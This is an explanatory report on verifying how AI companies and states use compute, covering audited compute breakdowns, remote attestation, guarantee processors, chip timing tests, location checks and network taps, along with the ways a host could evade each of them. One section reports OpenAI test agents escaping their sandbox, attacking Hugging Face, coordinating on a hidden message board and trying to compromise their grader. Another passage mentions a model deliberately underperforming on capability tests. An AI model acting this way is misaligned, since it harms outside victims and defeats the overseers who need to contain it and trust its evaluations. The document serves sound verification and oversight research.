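The company would then convert the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It can influence the result somewhat through the conversion rates it chooses. Suppose it uses 100 H100s to serve customers and 50 newer chips for research, and each newer chip does the work of two H100s. Research then takes half of the compute. If the company counts each newer chip as only 1.5 H100s, the research share appears to be 43%. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates.

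AI classifiers and staff would next decide which jobs count as capabilities work. These include experimenting on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using internal models to support any of these. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. They think this is tolerable as long as a company can't make large capability gains through jobs not classified as capabilities work.

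In one illustration, a company before any slowdown uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another 2% for customer requests that feed into training, for a capabilities total of 66%. Other customer requests take 19%, classifiers that look for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and the remaining 7% is idle. After the slowdown, the capabilities total falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

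Companies might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with their methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. They would also describe about 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute each one used. If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities work, the earlier sampling formula gives a 96% chance that the 30 would include at least one mislabelled project.

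Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's description. If they recognise one in ten, the chance of catching any falls to 26%. Repeating the exercise every two weeks would soon make up for bad luck, but it wouldn't help if the company always made such projects sound harmless.

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggested a way to avoid judging what counts as safety research. A company would have to use at least a set share of its compute, eventually perhaps 25%, for work whose results and most of whose code it published. If it used that compute for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. But a company might then keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, making those experiments less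 useful.

### How wrong could a verified disclosure be?

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors would check that the compute they can see matches the company's claimed breakdown, and that the company isn't using any compute they can't see. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks, including plans that don't limit compute directly. For example, a rule might bar a company from using a new model for its own research until months after training it. An auditor who hadn't accounted for all the company's chips couldn't tell whether some were already running the model.

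The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that parties can verify, today or in the near future, the amount of compute and how it is divided between training and inference. Dean and Larsen are less confident. They judge their basic procedure not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a stronger reason to lie. A company that reports the share of its compute used for research out of general openness gains little by lying, but each hour of unreported research is worth much more to a company that has promised to cut that share from 66% to 20% while competitors may be breaking the same promise.

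Dean and Larsen list seven classes of attack. Five affect the logging of work on the company's chips. The other two are doing research on computers outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work. Dean and Larsen are especially concerned about these two because they can happen without anyone lying outright, as staff adapt their work to the measure or give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or a group of employees might deceive the executives.

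A company could use outside computers by having a customer do its research for it. The customer might run the company's models to generate training data and sell the data back. The company's log would record this use of its models as ordinary service to a customer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposed that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure. This figure is a projection for a proposed scheme, not a measured error rate. In a blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any given detail.

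A figure like this can be trusted only if the auditor knows about all the company's chips, since compute missing from the inventory is also missing from the total. The auditor also needs enough access to question individual entries, and a definition of capabilities work that two auditors would apply in much the same way. AI Futures Project earlier proposed giving auditors the same access as privileged employees. It added that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the government harshly penalized false reports.

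If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, it would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%, but not 66%. It would be less adequate for checking a strict cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. A company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

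The same 6% error would be far too large to verify a ban on individual training runs. For a company with a million H100s, it equals 60,000 chips working all year. At 40% of full speed, those chips could complete seven runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

Penalties could deter companies from filing false reports. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include their compute figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later, the figures could go into financial disclosures or into reports required by a law with severe penalties for lying. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards who face such penalties to check the figures. Those checks would help against employees who hide work from management, but not against executives who have decided to lie.

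### The Hugging Face attack and its reviewers

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking exercises. About 1,200 of them escaped the closed environment they were meant to work in, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

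METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in an independent investigation published on 26 August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the main purpose seemed to be to find out how the scoring worked. The agents also sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express that draws on the investigation.

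Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source, so it had evidence of the break-in that didn't depend on OpenAI. METR had to rely on records from OpenAI for the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face's servers wouldn't show. Reviewers in this position can test whether the records agree with one another and with what the victim saw, but they can't show from the records alone that the company recorded everything or handed over everything it recorded. If the company gave an outside reviewer a hash of all its logs every day, it couldn't edit them undetected after an incident, but it could still leave events out.

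The attack also shows that a compute log may reveal little about what the chips were used to do. An honest entry for this test would have listed a cyber evaluation, the models, the number of chips and the hours, and all of it could have been correct while the agents were breaking into another company. OpenAI itself took about a week to trace the attack, so a developer may leave such an event out of its log without intending to deceive anyone.

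Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes how METR also reviewed data from Anthropic to try to explain why the company's progress sped up in late 2025. METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The underlying data aren't public, so outsiders have to trust METR's analysis and Anthropic's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, which would help readers judge how far to trust such a conclusion.

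In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators with continuing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could choose which records to open and question the people who made them, instead of waiting for a company to assemble a file after an incident. They would also have a better chance of noticing chips missing from the logs. But the records would still come from the company's own systems, and the evaluators could stay only as long as the company allowed.

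## Can AI chips report reliably on the company that runs them?

An AI chip could record its work and sign the record, as a test-ban seismometer signs its readings. Embedded evaluators would then depend less on the company's other systems. But the company owns the chip, chooses the software on the server around it, and can open the case at any time.

### What the operator controls on an ordinary server

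An AI server contains ordinary processors as well as AI chips. When it starts, it first runs firmware, the low-level software that sets up the memory and attached devices. The firmware loads the operating system, which loads the applications. Cloud companies usually add a hypervisor, a program that divides one server into several virtual machines for different customers.

The operator chooses the operating system, the hypervisor and the drivers, which pass messages between the operating system and the AI chips. The chip maker signs the chips' firmware, so the operator can't easily replace it with its own, but the operator controls many of the settings and decides when to install updates.

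AI chips already have counters that show how busy they are, but these are weak evidence against the operator. A host with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress them, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). For example, a monitoring program reads the counters through the driver, and a modified driver could report that a chip is 5% busy when it is 95% busy. Even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in sealed log that would preserve the true figure.

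### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area in which a program can run without the operator reading its data or altering it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program the server loaded there. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the main steps:

1. The chip maker puts a unique secret key in each chip and issues a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
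2. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record called the measurement.
3. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no software can read, so the operator sees only scrambled data.
4. The monitor sends a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the measurement and the version of the firmware.
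5. The monitor checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

The measurement works like a chain. Each time the server loads a program, the hardware calculates

new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the program)

If the host replaces a logging program with one that skips some jobs, the final measurement changes. The host can't change it back, because software can only add to the measurement and can't set it to a chosen value. The random number stops the host from resending an old report.

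The monitor has to trust different people at each step.

| Step | Whom the monitor must trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | The chip maker, and any government that can give it orders | The maker certifies an extra key, and whoever holds it can sign any report |
| Measurement | The chip's designers and the authors of its firmware | A flaw or hidden function records the wrong hash |
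| Protected memory | Whoever physically guards the server | An intruder reads the data or changes the program |
| Signed report | The authors of the firmware | The signing software contains a flaw that the monitor doesn't know about |
| Check | Whoever reviewed and built the program | The program has the expected hash but doesn't follow the rules |

Gloria Z considers the chip maker's key the hardest of these to accept, because anyone who can certify keys can produce valid reports without having a chip. The chip maker may also be the host. Google designs its own AI chips, so a report on Google's computing would probably depend on a key that Google issued.

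Physical protection is hard to guarantee against almost any host that owns its building. Researchers with physical access to servers have repeatedly defeated such protections. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats that the H100's confidential mode is meant to resist. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer worried about one dishonest administrator in a building with cameras and locked cages, but a monitor also has to worry about the host's staff who run the cameras and hold the keys.

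### What attestation leaves out

Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already built AI services around enclaves, using attestation to let users check that the company can't read their messages. Gloria Z suggests that auditors could use attestation to check compliance with other rules. For example, a company might show that its service sends every request through a misuse filter and logs the computing involved, without letting the auditor read any conversations.

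This works only if the measurement covers everything that affects the program's behaviour. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's design. If a setting outside the measurement can switch off the filter, the report looks the same whether the filter is on or off. The measurement also describes only what the server loaded at the start, so it does not show changes made by an attacker who later takes over the operating system.

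Compute accounting has a further problem, because attestation covers one enclave and not the whole machine. A hypervisor could start a second virtual machine on the same server for undeclared work. Neither virtual machine can see into the other, so the monitor would continue to receive genuine attestations from the first. Gloria Z gives an example in which a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and diverts 1% of its capacity. The diverted capacity, equivalent to 100 chips, would take about 116 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

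*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation to a whole data centre. Its processors, AI chips and network equipment would produce reports, and outsiders could check tamper-evident cameras and records of who entered. Aarne says that much of the technology exists in pieces but that nobody has standardised it, which makes it hard to write into a law or agreement.

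### A guarded processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes new hardware that would close the gap left by the second virtual machine. Each AI chip, with all its memory, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also observe some of what happened inside the chip. A hypervisor could still start a second virtual machine, but everything that machine sent to the AI chip or received from it would pass through the guarantee processor.

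The guarantee processor would sign and encrypt its records. Guarantee processors on different chips could combine their records, so a developer could prove it had trained a model with less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact number. This is the same idea as the red and green lights of an information barrier. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys. The parties could also have the circuit destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

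The guarantee processor could enforce rules as well as report on compliance. Petrie and colleagues' examples include:

- refusing to run a computation above a certain size without a current licence;
- requiring tests of a model's capabilities during training, and stopping the training if the model scores too high;
- letting a model run only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place;
- preventing a chip from working if it can't confirm roughly where it is.

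These rules could be set by the chip's owner, or by a group of states that would have to agree on any change. The processor might also require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. A state that left this type of agreement could then lose the use of its AI chips within months, whereas Iran's centrifuges kept working after Iran removed the IAEA's cameras. For the same reason, a state might refuse to depend on such chips. Petrie and colleagues discuss permanently guaranteeing some types of work, so that no later rule could block them.

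All this depends on an enclosure that can resist a determined state with the chip in its own building for years. The design would have to be open for anyone to inspect, and all parties would have to trust the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules are. Some rules also need research outside hardware. For instance, a developer might train a model to do badly on a capability test, and detecting this is an open problem.

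Commercial chips were still a long way from this design in 2026. Monfared and colleagues found that the AI chips on sale had no tamper-evident or trustworthy way of monitoring their use. In June, Gloria Z treated confidential virtual machines as much closer to practical use than approaches that need entirely new chips. Small security chips are further along. Projects such as OpenTitan produce open designs for them, and some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. A guarantee processor would have to do much more than these chips, because it would have to keep up with an AI chip that can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second with its neighbours.

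### Timing the answers of an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues tried to learn about a chip's activity without trusting the chip or its host. They gave the chip a task, checked the answer and measured how long it took. A chip that is busy with something else should answer late. The host can alter the drivers and counters, but doing so doesn't make the chip faster.

They tested four kinds of task on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the much smaller T4.

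| Task | What it tests | Chip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash is below a target | Spare computing capacity and memory | T4 | Answers were slower beside a small language model, and slower still beside a larger one |
| Square a large number again and again | Uninterrupted step-by-step work | T4 | Times were much more consistent than in the hash search, and shifted when a language model was running |
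| Multiply large matrices | The circuits that do most AI arithmetic | H100 | Larger language models caused longer delays |
| Hash random data stored in the chip's own memory | Whether the data is still there | H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was elsewhere |

In the hash search, the chip may find a suitable input on its first try or its millionth, so the monitor has to average many answers. Repeated squaring is more predictable because each step depends on the result of the one before, so the host can't shorten a puzzle by dividing it among more processors.

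In the memory test, the monitor fills 60 gigabytes of the chip's memory with random data, which the host can't compress. At unpredictable moments it sends a new random number, which the chip has to combine with data from many places in its memory. If the host has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters, some of the test data no longer fitted on the chip, and the chip took noticeably longer to answer.

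The first three tasks ran continuously, so they used extra power, and the hash search and squaring noticeably slowed the chip's ordinary work. The memory test used little power and barely affected speed, but it occupied three quarters of the memory of a standard 80-gigabyte H100, so it would suit a chip the host had declared idle better than one running a large model with permission. The test might help confirm the 504,000 idle chip-hours in the earlier example.

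A late answer shows that a chip is probably busy, but not what it is doing. The researchers ran their tasks beside models that were answering requests, and didn't test whether the delays would distinguish this from training. Small rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic reveal its type, which stops the host from using a different type of chip to answer. But the method can't tell one H100 from another, so an idle H100 could answer for a busy one. A monitor could make this harder by testing every declared chip at once, though the host could still use any undeclared H100s it has.

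Monfared and colleagues didn't calculate how often the tests would give a false alarm or miss a busy chip, and left the choice of thresholds to later work. In the memory test, the wait between checks was random and averaged one minute. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would run 14.4 million checks a day, and a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 14 false alarms a day. The researchers also moved the test data themselves to see the effect, and a move that a host was trying to hide would be harder to detect. They describe the results as statistical indicators rather than proof.

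### Would rival states accept each other's chips?

Petrie and colleagues see guarantee processors as a replacement for a trusted third party, which rival powers would find very hard to agree on. Gloria Z also favours hardware in the long run, partly because companies already have commercial reasons to improve it. Other researchers doubt that rivals could rely on each other's advanced chips, since nobody can prove such a chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya and colleagues designed their method of recording network traffic so that the two sides wouldn't need a processor they both trusted.

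The strength of the objection depends on who made the chips. If China monitored an American data centre full of Nvidia chips, an American company would have issued the keys behind every report, and China would have little reason to believe the reports. If the United States monitored Nvidia chips in China, it would have more confidence in the keys, but China might fear that the chips were being used to spy on it or could be switched off. Gloria Z accepts part of this objection and thinks relying only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty.

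She proposes open hardware, which experts from any country could inspect. Open designs would help them find deliberate back doors in the plans, but the monitor would still have to check whether the factory had followed those plans. States could also require signatures from several keys issued in different countries, so that no single chip maker could forge a report. Like the chain of three encryption units that Sandia designed for seismic stations, this would protect the signature but not the measurement that comes before it.

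The guarantee processor could also narrow the disagreement. This simpler processor would sit in the same enclosure as the AI chip and check everything that went in and out, so rivals wouldn't need to trust the chip fully. They would still have to trust the guarantee processor and the enclosure, and nobody has shown that either could satisfy two hostile states. Chip-based reporting is more plausible when a government wants to check companies on its own territory, especially if the chips come from a separate company it can inspect and punish.

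### Checking where chips are

The chip-based proposal closest to becoming law in the United States, the Chip Security Act, is much narrower. The bill, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

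One method is to time a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. The host can delay an answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes this method as hard to fool, though less precise than satellite positioning. However, if a smuggler extracted the key from the chip, a computer near the server could answer in the chip's place.

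Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timed signals with physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip electronically. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise added that timed signals have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement. CSET estimates that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from another in the same city.

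The bill doesn't require this method. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed periodic audits, certification by an American company that kept control of the chips, or other government-approved mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. A smuggler who knew the date could arrange for the right chips to be present. Rehman has no legal background, but random sampling is necessary elsewhere in verification for the same reason. The March 2026 version gives the government up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

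Unlike the guarantee processor, the bill wouldn't make chips enforce anything. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require a kill switch or any mechanism that would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.

The industry has disagreed about whether tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment on Foster's account.

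On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the operator installs a program on its own servers, which sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, attestation helps confirm that the hardware is genuine. Older Hopper chips, which include the H100, lack this feature, so their readings have less protection from a dishonest operator. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't explain how it would verify locations during an audit. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has announced no penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying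 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Three days later, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without moving them, so the chips would pass every location check. The US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on remote access in November 2026. To enforce them, the government needs to know who a cloud company's customers are, and it relies largely on the company's own records to find out.

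## Can taps and other external sensors work when neither side trusts the other's hardware?

A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data in a cable. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, its requests and the answers have to enter and leave the data centre by cable. A monitor could learn a good deal about the work inside by recording everything on those cables, without relying on what the chips report.

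*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a monitoring system based on taps. The institute favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it has an interest in showing that rivals could verify one. Naci Cankaya, who wrote the draft, presents it as a current best idea and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

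Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the host is a government working with all its companies, and the monitor is an equally capable government that wants to steal the host's model weights. Neither will rely on a processor the other made. In the design, each side therefore needs to trust only its own processors and a few optical parts simple enough for both to inspect.

An agreement might allow only approved models and forbid certain uses of them, such as fraud or secret influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks forbidden uses of approved models are the hardest violations to detect, and expects that a system that can detect them would also detect hidden training. The design therefore records individual requests instead of totals.

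### One request from capture to verdict

Suppose a customer asks a model to write an email in March, and the monitor checks the exchange in September.

1. The request enters a closed group of AI servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves through the same cable. They are part of a stream that also carries other customers' requests, file transfers and maintenance traffic. The tap cuts the stream into groups of packets and hashes each group, without working out where one message ends and the next begins.
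2. The hashes leave over an optical fibre that divides in two, so the host and the monitor receive the same ones and each notes the time. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The host keeps the readable data and an index of which hashes belong to which job. The monitor has only the hashes.
4. In September the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the email happens to be among them. The host has to load the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
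5. The host, the monitor and a third party each have a computer there that they trust. Each computer hashes the data, compares the result with the March hashes, reassembles the messages, and reruns the model to see if it gives the same answer. It then checks that the host had approval for the model and that the use was legal under the agreement.
6. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. If they find no problem, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

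If the host can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hash, the host has failed the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the model, or the equipment may have had a fault. If the computers' outputs don't match, no result is released and the two sides have to investigate.

The tap can be simple, with fixed circuits and no software, because all the difficult analysis happens later. The delay also helps the monitor, which can reanalyze the March records with better software, so a host that cheats has to hide the violation from future methods as well as current ones.

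### Splitters, one-way links and cross-checks

The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one continues into both. It has no electronics that could hide a secret function, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If a proper examination would destroy the splitter, the parties can make splitters easy to replace and send randomly chosen ones to a laboratory.

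The monitor's tap could hide information in the timing of the hashes or in faint variations of the light, so a copy of the hashes isn't enough to reassure the host. Desmedt's active warden had the same weakness in 1988. In Cankaya's draft, the hashes pass through a relay that the host controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light on its own schedule, so only the hashes get through. A second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the monitor's tap, which can check that the host hasn't changed the hashes.

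If the copy is wrong, the tap must alert the monitor, but it is in the host's building and its only connection to the monitor runs through the host's relay. Cankaya lists a secure way to send that alert among the unsolved problems.

The monitor's challenges reach the isolated computers through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The host also puts splitters on the link to watch for any light travelling backwards.

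The isolated computers can check each other only if they don't share a flaw, so they need different suppliers, hardware and software. A computer small enough for a government to trust completely is too slow to rerun a large model. Each party therefore has a small trusted computer control fast, untrusted chips that do the heavy calculation. The small computer sends these chips the customer's question but not the answer that the host claims the model gave, so rigged chips can't just repeat that answer.

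The monitor's computer could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, since a blocked result is a signal. Cankaya would limit how many such faults the parties tolerate. Ten bits would be a negligible share of a model's weights, but they were enough to identify a Minuteman silo. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter when a programmable computer has access to the host's secrets.

### What the host still controls

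| Stage | Who controls it | What the host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power, cables and access to the taps | Host, with the monitor watching | Cut the power or lay an untapped cable |
| Hashing the traffic | Monitor | Send data by a route that avoids the tap |
| Forwarding the hashes | Host | Delay or withhold them |
| Storing the readable data | Host | Lose or destroy it |
| Indexing the jobs | Host | Mislabel a job and hope that nobody checks it |
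| Checking the sample | Each party's own computer, in the host's building | Refuse to load the data, or close the room |
| Releasing the result | All parties together | Block it by making its own computer disagree |

The host can withhold evidence at almost every stage, but forging it would be much harder. The host would have to take over the monitor's taps and make them produce hashes that it could later match with innocent data.

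That protection depends on guarding the site. Cankaya doesn't expect seals or tamper-detecting enclosures to be enough against a capable state in the near future. The monitor would continuously watch the perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who entered and what they touched. It would also use sensors to check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and vetted guards from different backgrounds might help. The design removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, but it requires the monitor to station people and cameras on the host's land. The host can quickly remove them, as North Korea and Iran have shown.

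Cankaya's target is for the retrofit to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya thinks this would make the system politically and commercially acceptable, but the figures are not estimates of the actual cost. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, the limits would be $1 billion and $100 million. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months, which rules out waiting for new AI chips.

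### When does a small sample deter cheating?

The design does not aim to make every secret computation impossible. Like Shavit, Cankaya assumes a covert adversary, which cheats only if it can stay hidden, and takes the condition for deterring it from work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

chance of detection × cost of detection to the host > gain from cheating

Suppose the monitor checks each record with a probability of 0.1% and always recognises a violation in a record it checks. If a violation involves 5,000 records, the chance of catching at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%, but violations that involve fewer records are much harder to catch.

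| Records involved | Chance of detection | How many times the gain the cost must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 100 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 1.01 |

Sampling therefore works well against a long training run or an influence campaign with thousands of messages, but badly against a single request for help with a weapon, which has only a 0.1% chance of being in the sample. This is a weakness in a system meant to catch forbidden uses of approved models, since some of the most dangerous uses may need only a few requests. Repeated violations are more likely to be detected, and a host that commits a 10-record violation every week for a year has a 41% chance of being caught.

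The penalty for being caught cheating is political. Russia suffered no formal penalty when its monitoring stations went silent in 2019, and a host that expects similar treatment has little to fear from a 99% chance of detection. A host that can blame a failed check on faulty equipment also has less reason to fear being caught. The host can rehearse attacks on copies of the monitoring system and try only the ones that worked. However, it would have to defeat all the layers of protection at once, every time, and one mistake could expose it.

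The sampling rate also affects how much computing power the reruns use. Rerunning 0.1% of a data centre's work takes about 0.1% of its computing power if the rerun is as efficient as the original, and about 1% if the rerun needs ten times as much computation.

### A gateway that fingerprints a cluster's traffic

Cankaya also led the 2026 paper on fingerprinting a cluster's traffic, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Cankaya and colleagues describe one component in much more detail, a "Secure Gateway Device" on the connections between a data centre and the outside world. It would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop the host from doing that work.

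Hashing alone can't do this, because a packet has fields besides its main contents that a sender can use as a code. For example, someone connecting to the data centre can choose a port number. If port 5000 means 0 and port 5001 means 1, a thousand connections a second can carry about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway acts as an active warden, replacing these fields with random numbers. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.

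Neither side can choose the random numbers alone, since it could then encode messages in them. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If the host's bits are 1011 and the monitor's are 0110, the gateway writes a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. Both sides can watch the output through splitters to confirm that the gateway used the combined number.

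The parties also have to decide how many packets go into each hash. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and the model gives an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the monitor challenges that hash, the host has to supply the data for both conversations. Larger groups reduce the number of hashes to store but increase the work that has to be rerun for each challenge.

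Hashing packets in very small groups would also let the monitor guess their contents, as with any hash of a short record. A model might have a vocabulary of only 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the monitor could hash every possible token and look for a match. With 100 packets in each hash, there are far too many possibilities to try.

#### Speed and storage

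Cankaya and colleagues estimate the traffic for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In a common format, each token travels with about 200 bytes of labels and punctuation, so the total is 40 gigabytes a second. The host would have to store about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. At early 2026 prices, the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, and more efficient storage could make it many times smaller.

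Nobody has built the gateway. The researchers' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for that traffic, but it was written in the programming language Python and is a poor guide to how fast dedicated hardware could run. Other researchers have built an active warden that works at 100 gigabits a second, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing around $4,000 could hash about 410 gigabits a second. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the speed of the separate components doesn't show that the combined system would withstand an attack by a state.

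#### Secrets in the model's answers

The gateway's largest remaining leak is in the model's output text. Chips can make slightly different rounding errors when they repeat a calculation, so a rerun may not reproduce an answer exactly and the monitor has to tolerate small differences. A host could hide a message in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that they could carry about 0.1 bits per token, even with a good method of rerunning the model.

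A cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second in this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes every chip is serving customers at full speed and the host controls all the answers. At a tenth of that rate, sending the model out would take less than a month. Exact reruns would stop most of the leak, so the gateway's usefulness depends heavily on progress in recomputation.

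Faked breakdowns are a much smaller problem. A cluster of this size might have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The host could send up to 13 bits by choosing where each failure cuts off an answer, which adds up to roughly one kilobit a day.

The design also doesn't restrict hidden messages going into the data centre. The host could put instructions for a secret job inside ordinary-looking customer requests, and the gateway would let them through.

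### Limiting the traffic between groups of chips

Training is harder to tap than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can hold a model and run it for customers by itself, so a monitor only needs to tap the cables that carry text in and out. In a large training run, many groups work on different data and repeatedly combine their proposed changes to the weights. That traffic stays inside the data centre and is far heavier than the text traffic.

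Cankaya suggests that the monitor could either treat the entire training cluster as one closed group or tap the internal links and examine random samples of the traffic. Internal taps would need splitters that work on signals changing 53 to 112 billion times a second. Amodo Design, an engineering company that develops taps for AI verification, is still investigating whether that is practical.

Another approach is to make the links between groups too slow for training. According to Cankaya and colleagues, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explored how network equipment outside the servers could enforce such limits.

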